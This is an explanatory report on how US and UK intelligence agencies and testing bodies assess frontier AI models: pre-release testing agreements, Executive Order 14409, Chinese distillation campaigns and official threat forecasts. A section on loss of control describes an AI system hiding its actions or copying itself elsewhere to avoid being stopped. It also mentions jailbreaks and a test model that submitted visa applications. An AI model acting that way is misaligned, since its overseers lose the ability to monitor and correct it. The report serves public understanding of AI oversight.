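# Intelligence agencies and frontier AI: how states assess advanced models, and whether they have capabilities they do not disclose

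## The agencies, the models and three meanings of "undisclosed capability"

Intelligence and security agencies collect secret information for their governments, break codes, and protect the state's secrets and networks. They now use AI in all of this work. Government bodies in the United States and Britain test the most capable AI models, sometimes before the public can use them, and agencies run AI on networks that outsiders never see. What do these agencies know about advanced AI that the public does not?

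"Undisclosed capability" could mean several things. An agency may have seen test results for a model that its developer has not released. It may know of a weakness that a model found, as the US government did before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their encryption findings in December 2026. It may have used a commercial model on intercepted messages and not disclosed the results. Or a state may have built a better model than any company has and kept it secret. This last claim is much bigger than the others and needs much more evidence.

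### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary in 2026. The American developers that come up most often in dealings with the government are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini).

Developers build such a model in stages, of which the first and usually the largest is pretraining. A program with a huge number of adjustable values predicts the next fragment of a text, and the values are then adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of fragments, the program learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs have passed 10^25. They count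 the chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. During post-training, the next stage, developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems or for giving responses that people prefer. Before release, testers look for the model's most dangerous capabilities through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most it can do. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests and put filters around it. The version customers get may therefore do less than the version testers had, for instance on hacking or biology.

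All this takes time, and the company can use the model internally in the meantime. For weeks or months, the company and any government testers it has given access to the model know things about the state of AI that its customers don't.

### What classification does

Classification is a legal control on who may see information. US officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. To read a classified document, an official needs a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see it. Leaking it can be a crime. Classified information must also stay on approved equipment, such as a classified network, which is a computer network cut off from the public internet.

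A developer that keeps quiet about a new model is protecting a trade secret, which it can publish whenever it likes. Its employees can change jobs or talk to reporters at the risk of a lawsuit. In the US, information can generally be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it. An agency's test of a model may therefore be top secret, even though the company's own test of the same model is usually just private.

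An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a classified programme exists, so a lack of public records is weaker evidence that there is no programme than it would be for an ordinary government project. It is still some evidence, since large projects are hard to hide completely.

### The American agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Pentagon, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. Spying and protecting networks can conflict, because an agency that learns of a software flaw can either have it repaired or use it to spy. A model that is good at finding flaws makes this choice more frequent.

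The NSA's protective work covers what the law calls national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises these as systems operated by or for the federal government that involve intelligence, codes, military command or weapons. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, also gave the NSA's director the power to decide which products are "covered frontier models", meaning those that pass a classified threshold of hacking ability.

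The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, handles much of the agency's contact with AI companies. Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's director of research, told the trade publication MeriTalk in 2024 that the centre helped national security agencies and defence contractors to secure their AI, and was ready to do the same for AI companies. The job has grown since. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes a new presidential assignment to build partnerships with willing companies. The work could include joint exercises in attacking models, help with vetting staff, and tighter security at data centres.

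Another part of that assignment is defence against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the government's civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, publicly accused China-based companies of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. Agencies publish some of what they learn about AI when a warning is useful to them.

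The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses intelligence of every kind for the president. Its role in AI is less clear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the partnership assignment, is addressed to the CIA's director, among others. But Horizon found no task assigned to the CIA by name in either the memorandum or the executive order. Horizon expects the agency to use AI in its own work and to analyse foreign technology, though this is only a reasonable guess.

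The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Under the memorandum, the DNI leads in setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI, including rivals' models, their applications and the policies behind them. If the US government knows of a Chinese system that the public has never heard of, the DNI probably brings that knowledge together.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's civilian office for testing AI models, not an intelligence agency. It has voluntary agreements with the leading American developers, evaluates abilities that matter for national security, and has examined foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4.

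In June 2026 CAISI's future looked doubtful. The executive order gave its parent agency only a consulting role, and Horizon noted reports that some testing might move to the NSA, while OpenAI and others argued for keeping it under civilian control. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the voluntary reviews were still inside the Commerce Department four months later. Its sources said that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already gone through them. The choice of tester affects how much outsiders can learn, because a civilian office can usually publish its methods, whereas the threshold that the NSA's director applies is secret.

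### Britain and the Five Eyes

Britain divides the work similarly. GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA, also combines interception, codebreaking and protection. Most of GCHQ's work is secret, but its National Cyber Security Centre exists largely to advise companies and the public. MI5, the domestic security service, deals with terrorism and foreign espionage inside the country, including the theft of technology from laboratories and firms.

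The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is mainly responsible for testing frontier models. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the UK government's science and technology department, outside the intelligence agencies. It resembles CAISI more than the NSA, and it publishes a good deal.

The two countries share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in an alliance known as the Five Eyes, which grew out of codebreaking cooperation in the Second World War. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies said in a joint statement, which the NSA published, that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk and that they had to act quickly. If one member has a secret about AI, the other four may well know it, though no public list shows what they share.

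### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. The Force deals with AI in general, not only with machines far beyond human ability. Its name follows an order Trump had signed the week before, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Riley 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

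The group coordinates the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley reports that the group's charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

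The Force must report to the president on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of 15 October, when members adopted its charter at their first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on what agencies can do under their existing powers. At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

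*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned reporting system that is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at AI companies. This is the most important item for the question of who knows what, because if it works, officials will hear about failures inside the companies that the public may hear about later or never. Michael is to build the system. He is a slightly odd choice, because Curi places him among the officials most wary of new regulation, while Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight.

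So far the Force has relied on voluntary commitments. AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, and the first meeting covered no new laws or rules. By early December, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This will give another group a view inside the companies. The Justice Department has since added a confusingly similar body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) says it is supposed to keep bad actors from manipulating the technology.

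### Three things the phrase can mean

People who say a government has "undisclosed AI capabilities" may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The most ordinary meaning is an unreleased company model, which a developer has trained and may use internally but has not made available to the public. Such models certainly exist. Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. That model made the news because of what it did, and a test model that causes no trouble may never be mentioned. Evidence of unreleased models comes mostly from the companies' safety reports, their incident disclosures, the dates on which they finished and released a model, and what current and former employees say. None of this evidence implies that a government has undisclosed capabilities of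 its own.

Secret state use is an agency's undisclosed use of a commercial or adapted model, or an undisclosed result obtained with one. The US Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. The hosting is public, but a result that a weapons designer obtained there might not be. The category includes models that an agency has retrained on its own secret data, since a company still did the expensive original training. US policy favours this route. The June memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Contracts, budgets and job advertisements can show that an agency has a model, but its findings usually become public only through leaks, court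 cases or declassification, sometimes decades later.

A secret state model would be a frontier model that a state has built itself and hidden from the public. No confirmed example exists. Hypothetically, the NSA could buy tens of thousands of chips through intermediaries, install them at a military site, hire a few hundred researchers away from the companies, and train a model better than any on the market. Proof that an agency secretly uses Claude or ChatGPT would not be evidence that it had built a model of its own. Herrera told MeriTalk that large language models cost a great deal to make and very little to use. An agency could hide its use of somebody else's model inside an existing computer room, but to build a frontier model in secret it would have to conceal the chips, the electricity, the money and the absence of several hundred well-known specialists from their usual jobs.

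## What intelligence agencies say they fear from advanced AI

Intelligence agencies keep most of what they know about AI secret, but the American and British ones publish warnings. They worry about large-scale hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the copying of American models, a surprise advance by a rival state, and AI systems that escape human control. They give a probability for some of these dangers and only a general statement of concern for others.

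### How analysts reach a judgement

An assessment usually begins with a question from policymakers, such as whether a Chinese company will soon have a model that can break into power grids. Collectors look for evidence by recruiting human sources, intercepting messages, studying satellite images and reading published papers. Analysts then compare the material, asking how a source could know what he claims, whether he has a reason to lie, and what else could explain an intercept. They end with a judgement, often about the future, that no single piece of evidence proves.

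Analysts can rate the likelihood of a judgement separately from their confidence in it. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. Confidence is a rating (high, moderate or low) of the evidence behind that probability. An analyst might think that a Chinese laboratory will probably match the best American model within a year, but have low confidence in this because her only source is an engineer who left the laboratory in the spring. Even high-confidence judgements can be wrong. In 2002 the US agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

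Agencies also assign probabilities to the words they use for likelihood. In the American standard, "likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 percent or more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies a similar scale to every judgement it makes, in which "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent and a "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, much higher than the phrase suggests in ordinary English.

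This way of working suits armies and missile programmes, which belong to states, take years to build and can be photographed by satellite. The best evidence about frontier AI is in private companies' training records and internal tests. US law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect on Americans, so they depend largely on what American developers choose to share about their models. They are allowed to spy on foreign developers, but they have to know what to look for.

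Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, doubts that case officers would recognise valuable information about AI. He gives his own views in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal. Headquarters tells case officers, who recruit and run human sources, what information it wants. An officer who comes across something outside that list may not recognise its value and so won't report it. Every officer knows to report news of the Chinese military, but Mulligan is less sure that one would react to talk of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips. He wants every case officer to have basic training in AI.

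Mulligan also warns that AI can contaminate the evidence. A source who has lost his access but wants to keep his pay could give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and his own past reports, and get back plausible false intelligence. Mulligan thinks some agents may already be doing this, though he gives no examples.

Agencies also worry about the pace of change. The latest Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), the main American public document, uses information available up to 14 March and mostly covers the following year. By 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies were warning that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. If they are right, an annual assessment of AI could be wrong well before the next edition.

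### Hacking at scale

Attackers study software patches to locate the flaws they fix, then write programs that exploit those flaws against organisations that have not yet installed the patches. A model that speeds up this work leaves defenders less time to install a patch, and many copies of it can attack many targets at once. Models can also find flaws that nobody has reported, for which no patch exists.

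The British forecasts are the easiest to check because they have dates and stated likelihoods. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It was slightly less certain in its May 2025 assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, calling such an increase "highly likely", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve in time.

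Some of these fears have already come true. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that criminals had used an AI tool the previous August in an extortion operation against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days by 2025, and that the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further.

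Showing that AI has raised the total number of attacks is much harder. The NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on that infrastructure to hostile states but did not say how many involved AI. The 2024 forecast also gave no figure for the increase, so almost any rise would have fulfilled it. Horne's newer forecast is more specific. He predicts that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

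In their March 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies wrote that hostile hackers would "almost certainly" continue their attacks, but the chapter on cyber threats does not mention AI. The separate AI chapter's only remark on cyber operations is that AI could influence both offence and defence. Three months later, though, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber agencies, including officials from the NSA and CISA, wrote that they expected frontier models to transform hacking and defence and to exceed industry's expectations. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

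Different people wrote the two documents for different readers, which explains some of the contrast. The June statement urges company boards to install software patches faster and replace old systems. It gives no likelihood or confidence level for its forecast and cites no test or incident. The forecast may be based on classified information seen that spring, or simply on AI companies' own announcements.

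So far their timing looks reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the encryption weaknesses in December, less than six months after the statement, although the companies found them in their own testing and not in an attack.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

A group that wants a biological weapon has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it, keep it effective and deliver it. It can fail at any step for lack of knowledge or practical skill. Agencies fear that a model could fill in for a missing expert by explaining methods and working out why an attempt failed, so that more groups would succeed. Chemical weapons present similar obstacles. For nuclear weapons, the main barrier is usually getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model's advice does not supply.

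The public American assessment hardly addresses this fear. In March 2026 the agencies devoted more than two pages to weapons of mass destruction without naming AI. They came closest when they wrote that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and synthetic biology, "could lead to novel biological threats". The word "could" is not a term on the probability scale, so it doesn't indicate how likely they think this is. In 2024 they were slightly more direct and, according to Defense One, raised the hypothetical use of AI to develop new chemical weapons.

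One reason for the silence may be that the assessment is mostly about states. The agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" already have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. Those governments need a model's help less than a small group without trained scientists does. The agencies may also keep their views classified, because explaining where AI helps most could help a weapons maker. Mulligan lists the use of language models in biological warfare among the topics on which spies should collect intelligence. No agency has publicly described an attack with such a weapon that AI made possible, so this warning is still conjecture. Tests of models provide better public evidence.

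### Copying American models

A rival could steal a whole model by copying the file that contains its trained values, through hacking or with an insider's help. Distillation requires only access to the model's answers, which paying customers have.

The method goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer of a weaker "student" model uses the answers to adjust the student's parameters until it responds similarly. If both models belong to the same company, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text, which contain more information than the fragment the teacher picks. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, but the student can still acquire much of the teacher's skill on the kinds of question the developer asked, while remaining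 weaker on others.

Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defends legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation but objects to large-scale, covert distillation of proprietary technology. In an April memo to federal agencies, he accused actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale" copying. In July the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

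The NSA, the FBI and CISA repeated the charge in far more detail in their advisory of 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and traced the campaigns back to late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models for its Kimi series, and that DeepSeek had used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to generate training data. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to hide who was making them. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

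The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had persuaded many investors that a frontier model could be cheap. They said the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

There is fairly good evidence that large copying campaigns took place. Before the advisory, Anthropic had described three by Chinese laboratories. According to Just Security, one reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and MiniMax's campaign involved over 13 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses but can see its own traffic. The agencies believe that the copying narrowed the gap with American models and cut development costs, ExecutiveGov reports, but to measure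 this properly, an outsider would need to know how each Chinese model would have performed without the copied answers.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they did not allege that Beijing gave the orders. If they used "likely" in its standard sense, they put the chance that Beijing knew at between 55 and 80 percent. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice, goes further than their wording. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

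As one defence, the agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of this would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Identifying the right accounts is also hard. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had had "mixed success", partly because strict controls make their products harder to use.

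Even if every allegation is true, the advisory is weak evidence of a hidden Chinese lead. A company distils a rival's model mainly because that model is better than its own. Distillation helps the company catch up, but it provides no answers that the original model could not produce.

### A rival's surprise advance

A surprise would require a rival to gain an important ability first and hide it long enough to use it. The rival might, for example, find flaws in military networks faster than anyone else could repair them. American spies have long worried about something like this. Mulligan recounts that the CIA was already studying Soviet advances in artificial intelligence in 1964, including a system that judged how serious a burn was.

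In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies call China "the most capable competitor" and write that it aims to displace the US as the leader in AI by 2030, but they give no probability that it will succeed and no estimate of how far behind it is. They are more direct about Taiwan, assessing in the same document that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. The agencies may have an equally direct judgement on Chinese AI in a classified version, or they may not know enough to make one.

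On 5 June 2026, in its memorandum on AI and national security, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security, the economy or competitiveness. The order covers chips, data centres, cloud services and training data as well as finished models. The Secretary of State must also plan how to share the findings with allies. A classified annex was due within 90 days. These instructions don't reveal what the agencies have found, but they suggest that the president's staff wanted to know more than they were getting.

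Much of the work is probably ordinary espionage. Mulligan's list of useful topics includes the performance of frontier models, the evasion of export controls, new sources of training data and incidents in which developers lose control of a system. He thinks AI researchers may have unusual motives for talking, since many have mixed feelings about their work and some would care little which country wins. A case officer might do better with them by arguing that only the United States can make sure AI is developed carefully.

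Agencies fear that rival states could catch up quickly or may have a secret lead. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the Five Eyes statement to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might soon match American capabilities and gain much stronger hacking tools. The distillation campaigns make this more plausible for China. The public evidence for a secret lead is much weaker, and China's shortage of advanced chips is evidence against one.

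### AI systems that escape human control

In the usual account of how control could fail, a system has a goal and access to tools such as email, money or other computers, and it pursues the goal in a way its operators did not intend. If being interrupted would keep it from reaching the goal, it may hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. The operators lose control when they can no longer see what it is doing or stop it.

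MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, devoted most of his annual speech on 16 October 2025 to terrorists and hostile states, but he also said that his service had to think ahead about AI that acts on its own and "may evade human oversight and control" (quoted by the House of Lords Library). He said that he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

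McCallum gave no likelihood, timescale or example of a system that had escaped human control. The House of Lords Library describes both the probability and the possible impact of losing control as uncertain. The speech shows that MI5 takes the risk seriously enough to study it, but it is not evidence that MI5 knows of a secret incident.

The American agencies are briefer. In March they called it "essential" that humans keep control of machines and of how people use AI, and wrote that autonomy carried risks requiring careful engineering before broad deployment. They attached no probability to this either. The June memorandum makes controllability a condition for the AI that national security agencies adopt, and defines it as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also addresses loss of control to suppliers by requiring those agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or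 alter a system they depend on.

The fear of a system that nobody can stop has the least public evidence of all the official fears. The Super Intelligence Force's first case, a test model that submits visa applications, is far less serious than that. But if a serious incident happened during testing, the developer would probably know first, and agencies would learn of it only through reporting rules, voluntary disclosure or espionage.

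Chinese officials have expressed similar concerns, though China publishes nothing quite like the American threat assessment. China joined the United States and Britain in signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists risks including the misuse of AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that replicates itself and tries to take control from humans. These are the views of diplomats and regulators, and it is not publicly known what China's intelligence services tell its leaders about American models.

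### Do agencies have an interest in alarm?

An agency that warns of a threat can gain money, staff and legal powers, and after a disaster people blame it far more for failing to warn than for raising a false alarm. In the June memorandum, for example, the White House ordered more intelligence on foreign AI and also called for high-security AI computing facilities and told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI specialists. The agencies may need these resources, but they also benefit from getting them, so their judgment of the need is hardly neutral.

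Warnings can also help build support for new policy. The Next Web observes that advisories naming companies and models, as the September one did, tend to appear shortly before talk of sanctions. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, argues that American beliefs about Chinese copying are shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not". American AI companies gain when the government treats their competitors as thieves. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing some of these American companies, accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

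Some critics make the opposite complaint, that intelligence agencies say too little about threats. The National Interest (2026) praised much of the 2026 threat assessment but found that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including specific hostile cyber operations already under way. Defense One noted that intelligence officials had told Congress at length about AI in election interference and propaganda in 2024, but that the subject was almost absent from both the report and the hearing in 2026. By then, an administration hostile to work against disinformation had closed a State Department office and pressed social media companies to moderate less. European officials were still warning about these uses of AI that same week.

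Political pressure can therefore lead agencies to understate a threat in a published assessment as well as overstate it, and a threat's absence from the public version is little evidence of whether analysts worry about it. A forecast with a date and a stated likelihood is harder to distort, because anyone can check it later. The NCSC publishes such forecasts about AI. The American agencies, which have better access to the leading developers than any other government's, give no likelihoods for AI's dangers in the AI chapter of their 2026 assessment.

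## How governments get to test models before release

Companies decide whether American officials get access to a model before its release, because no federal statute requires them to provide it. Britain also relies on voluntary access. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since the government buys a lot of AI and its testers know things about weapons and hacking that a company can't look up.

### The 2024 arrangements

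The first formal American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses the institute. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, as UK AISI announced at the time.

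Two months later, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing among agencies. The institute led the unclassified tests, which covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, led the testing for nuclear risk. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

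Some of this testing has to be secret. To find out whether a model can give useful information about bomb design, a tester must compare its answers with real secrets. Those can't go to a company's servers, so the model has to go to a government laboratory. Biden therefore told the Energy Department to work out the legal and technical means of moving companies' models into its facilities quickly. The department was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it both as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training to improve its performance. A government that simulates a chemical or biological weapons programme for a test may appear to be running a real one, so Biden also asked for safeguards against that misunderstanding.

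NSM-25 required agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, but developers could refuse testing.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated and said its "ideological mandates" had burdened the adoption of AI. The public text of the replacement memorandum has no comparable division of testing by type of danger. The White House gave the NSA's director, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. But these seem intended mainly to check that a system is reliable and secure enough for agencies to use, whereas Biden had wanted to know how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. The classified annex may preserve some of the old assignments.

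### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, five developers then had agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

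The agreements allow tests in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Intelligence officers may therefore test a model that a company has shared with a civilian office. NIST did not name the agencies involved in its announcement, though the NSA is an obvious candidate.

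Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about how good the program would have been. They want to know what someone could do with the model after stealing it or finding a way around its refusals.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not break down the total by model or developer, or say how many evaluations took place before release.

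Meta was not on the list, and in June the White House publicly urged it to submit its models too (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A large developer could evidently stay out for some time, though it would face public pressure.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, supported having a civilian office in charge and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Four weeks later, Trump gave the most important decision to the NSA.

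### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump was supposed to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, considers this a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order hardly changed.

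But the shorter period does matter to developers. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June and the next version, Fable 5.1, 84 days later on 1 September. A full 90-day wait would have been longer than the time Fable 5 spent as the company's newest Fable model.

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the testing arrangements. Clause (a) gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test and score models' hacking abilities. They must also set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director decides which models meet it, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that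 its model is covered without learning exactly why.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that attackers could use detailed tests to improve their own systems, which is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. But if the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats developers consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, and proposes that federally funded research centres with the necessary clearances check the assessments.

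The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so any test of its biological knowledge would have to happen under another arrangement, such as the CAISI agreements.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer.

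If the model is covered, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* explains, so the many press reports that described a 30-day review before public release were mistaken. If the NSA's director decided on 1 March that a model was covered and the government got access the same day, hospitals and banks on the partner list might receive it on 31 March, and everyone else in May. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* also warns that the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days. The order puts no limit on the partner stage, so in principle a covered model might never reach the public.

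The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and safeguards against insiders who might leak or steal the model. It does not require the company to hand over the model's trained weights. It also does not specify how officials should use their 30 days, although the obvious use is to find and fix weaknesses in government systems before anyone else can exploit them.

The third part of clause (b) lets the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need covered models for defence. But he sets no criteria for choosing partners, and early access to a frontier model is commercially valuable. Just Security expects the arrangement to favour large developers and companies with good connections in Washington. The Federation of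 American Scientists wants NIST to publish selection criteria.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer can decline every step without breaking the order. Trump gave up little by including this clause, because a licensing system would have required a statute and the order invokes none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark still gives a future licensing system the measure it would need of when a model has become dangerous. The government also has other powers, and it used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. Because of this, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

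The agencies finished on time, or nearly so. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Campus Technology reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, so the largest developers know more about the framework than the public does. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

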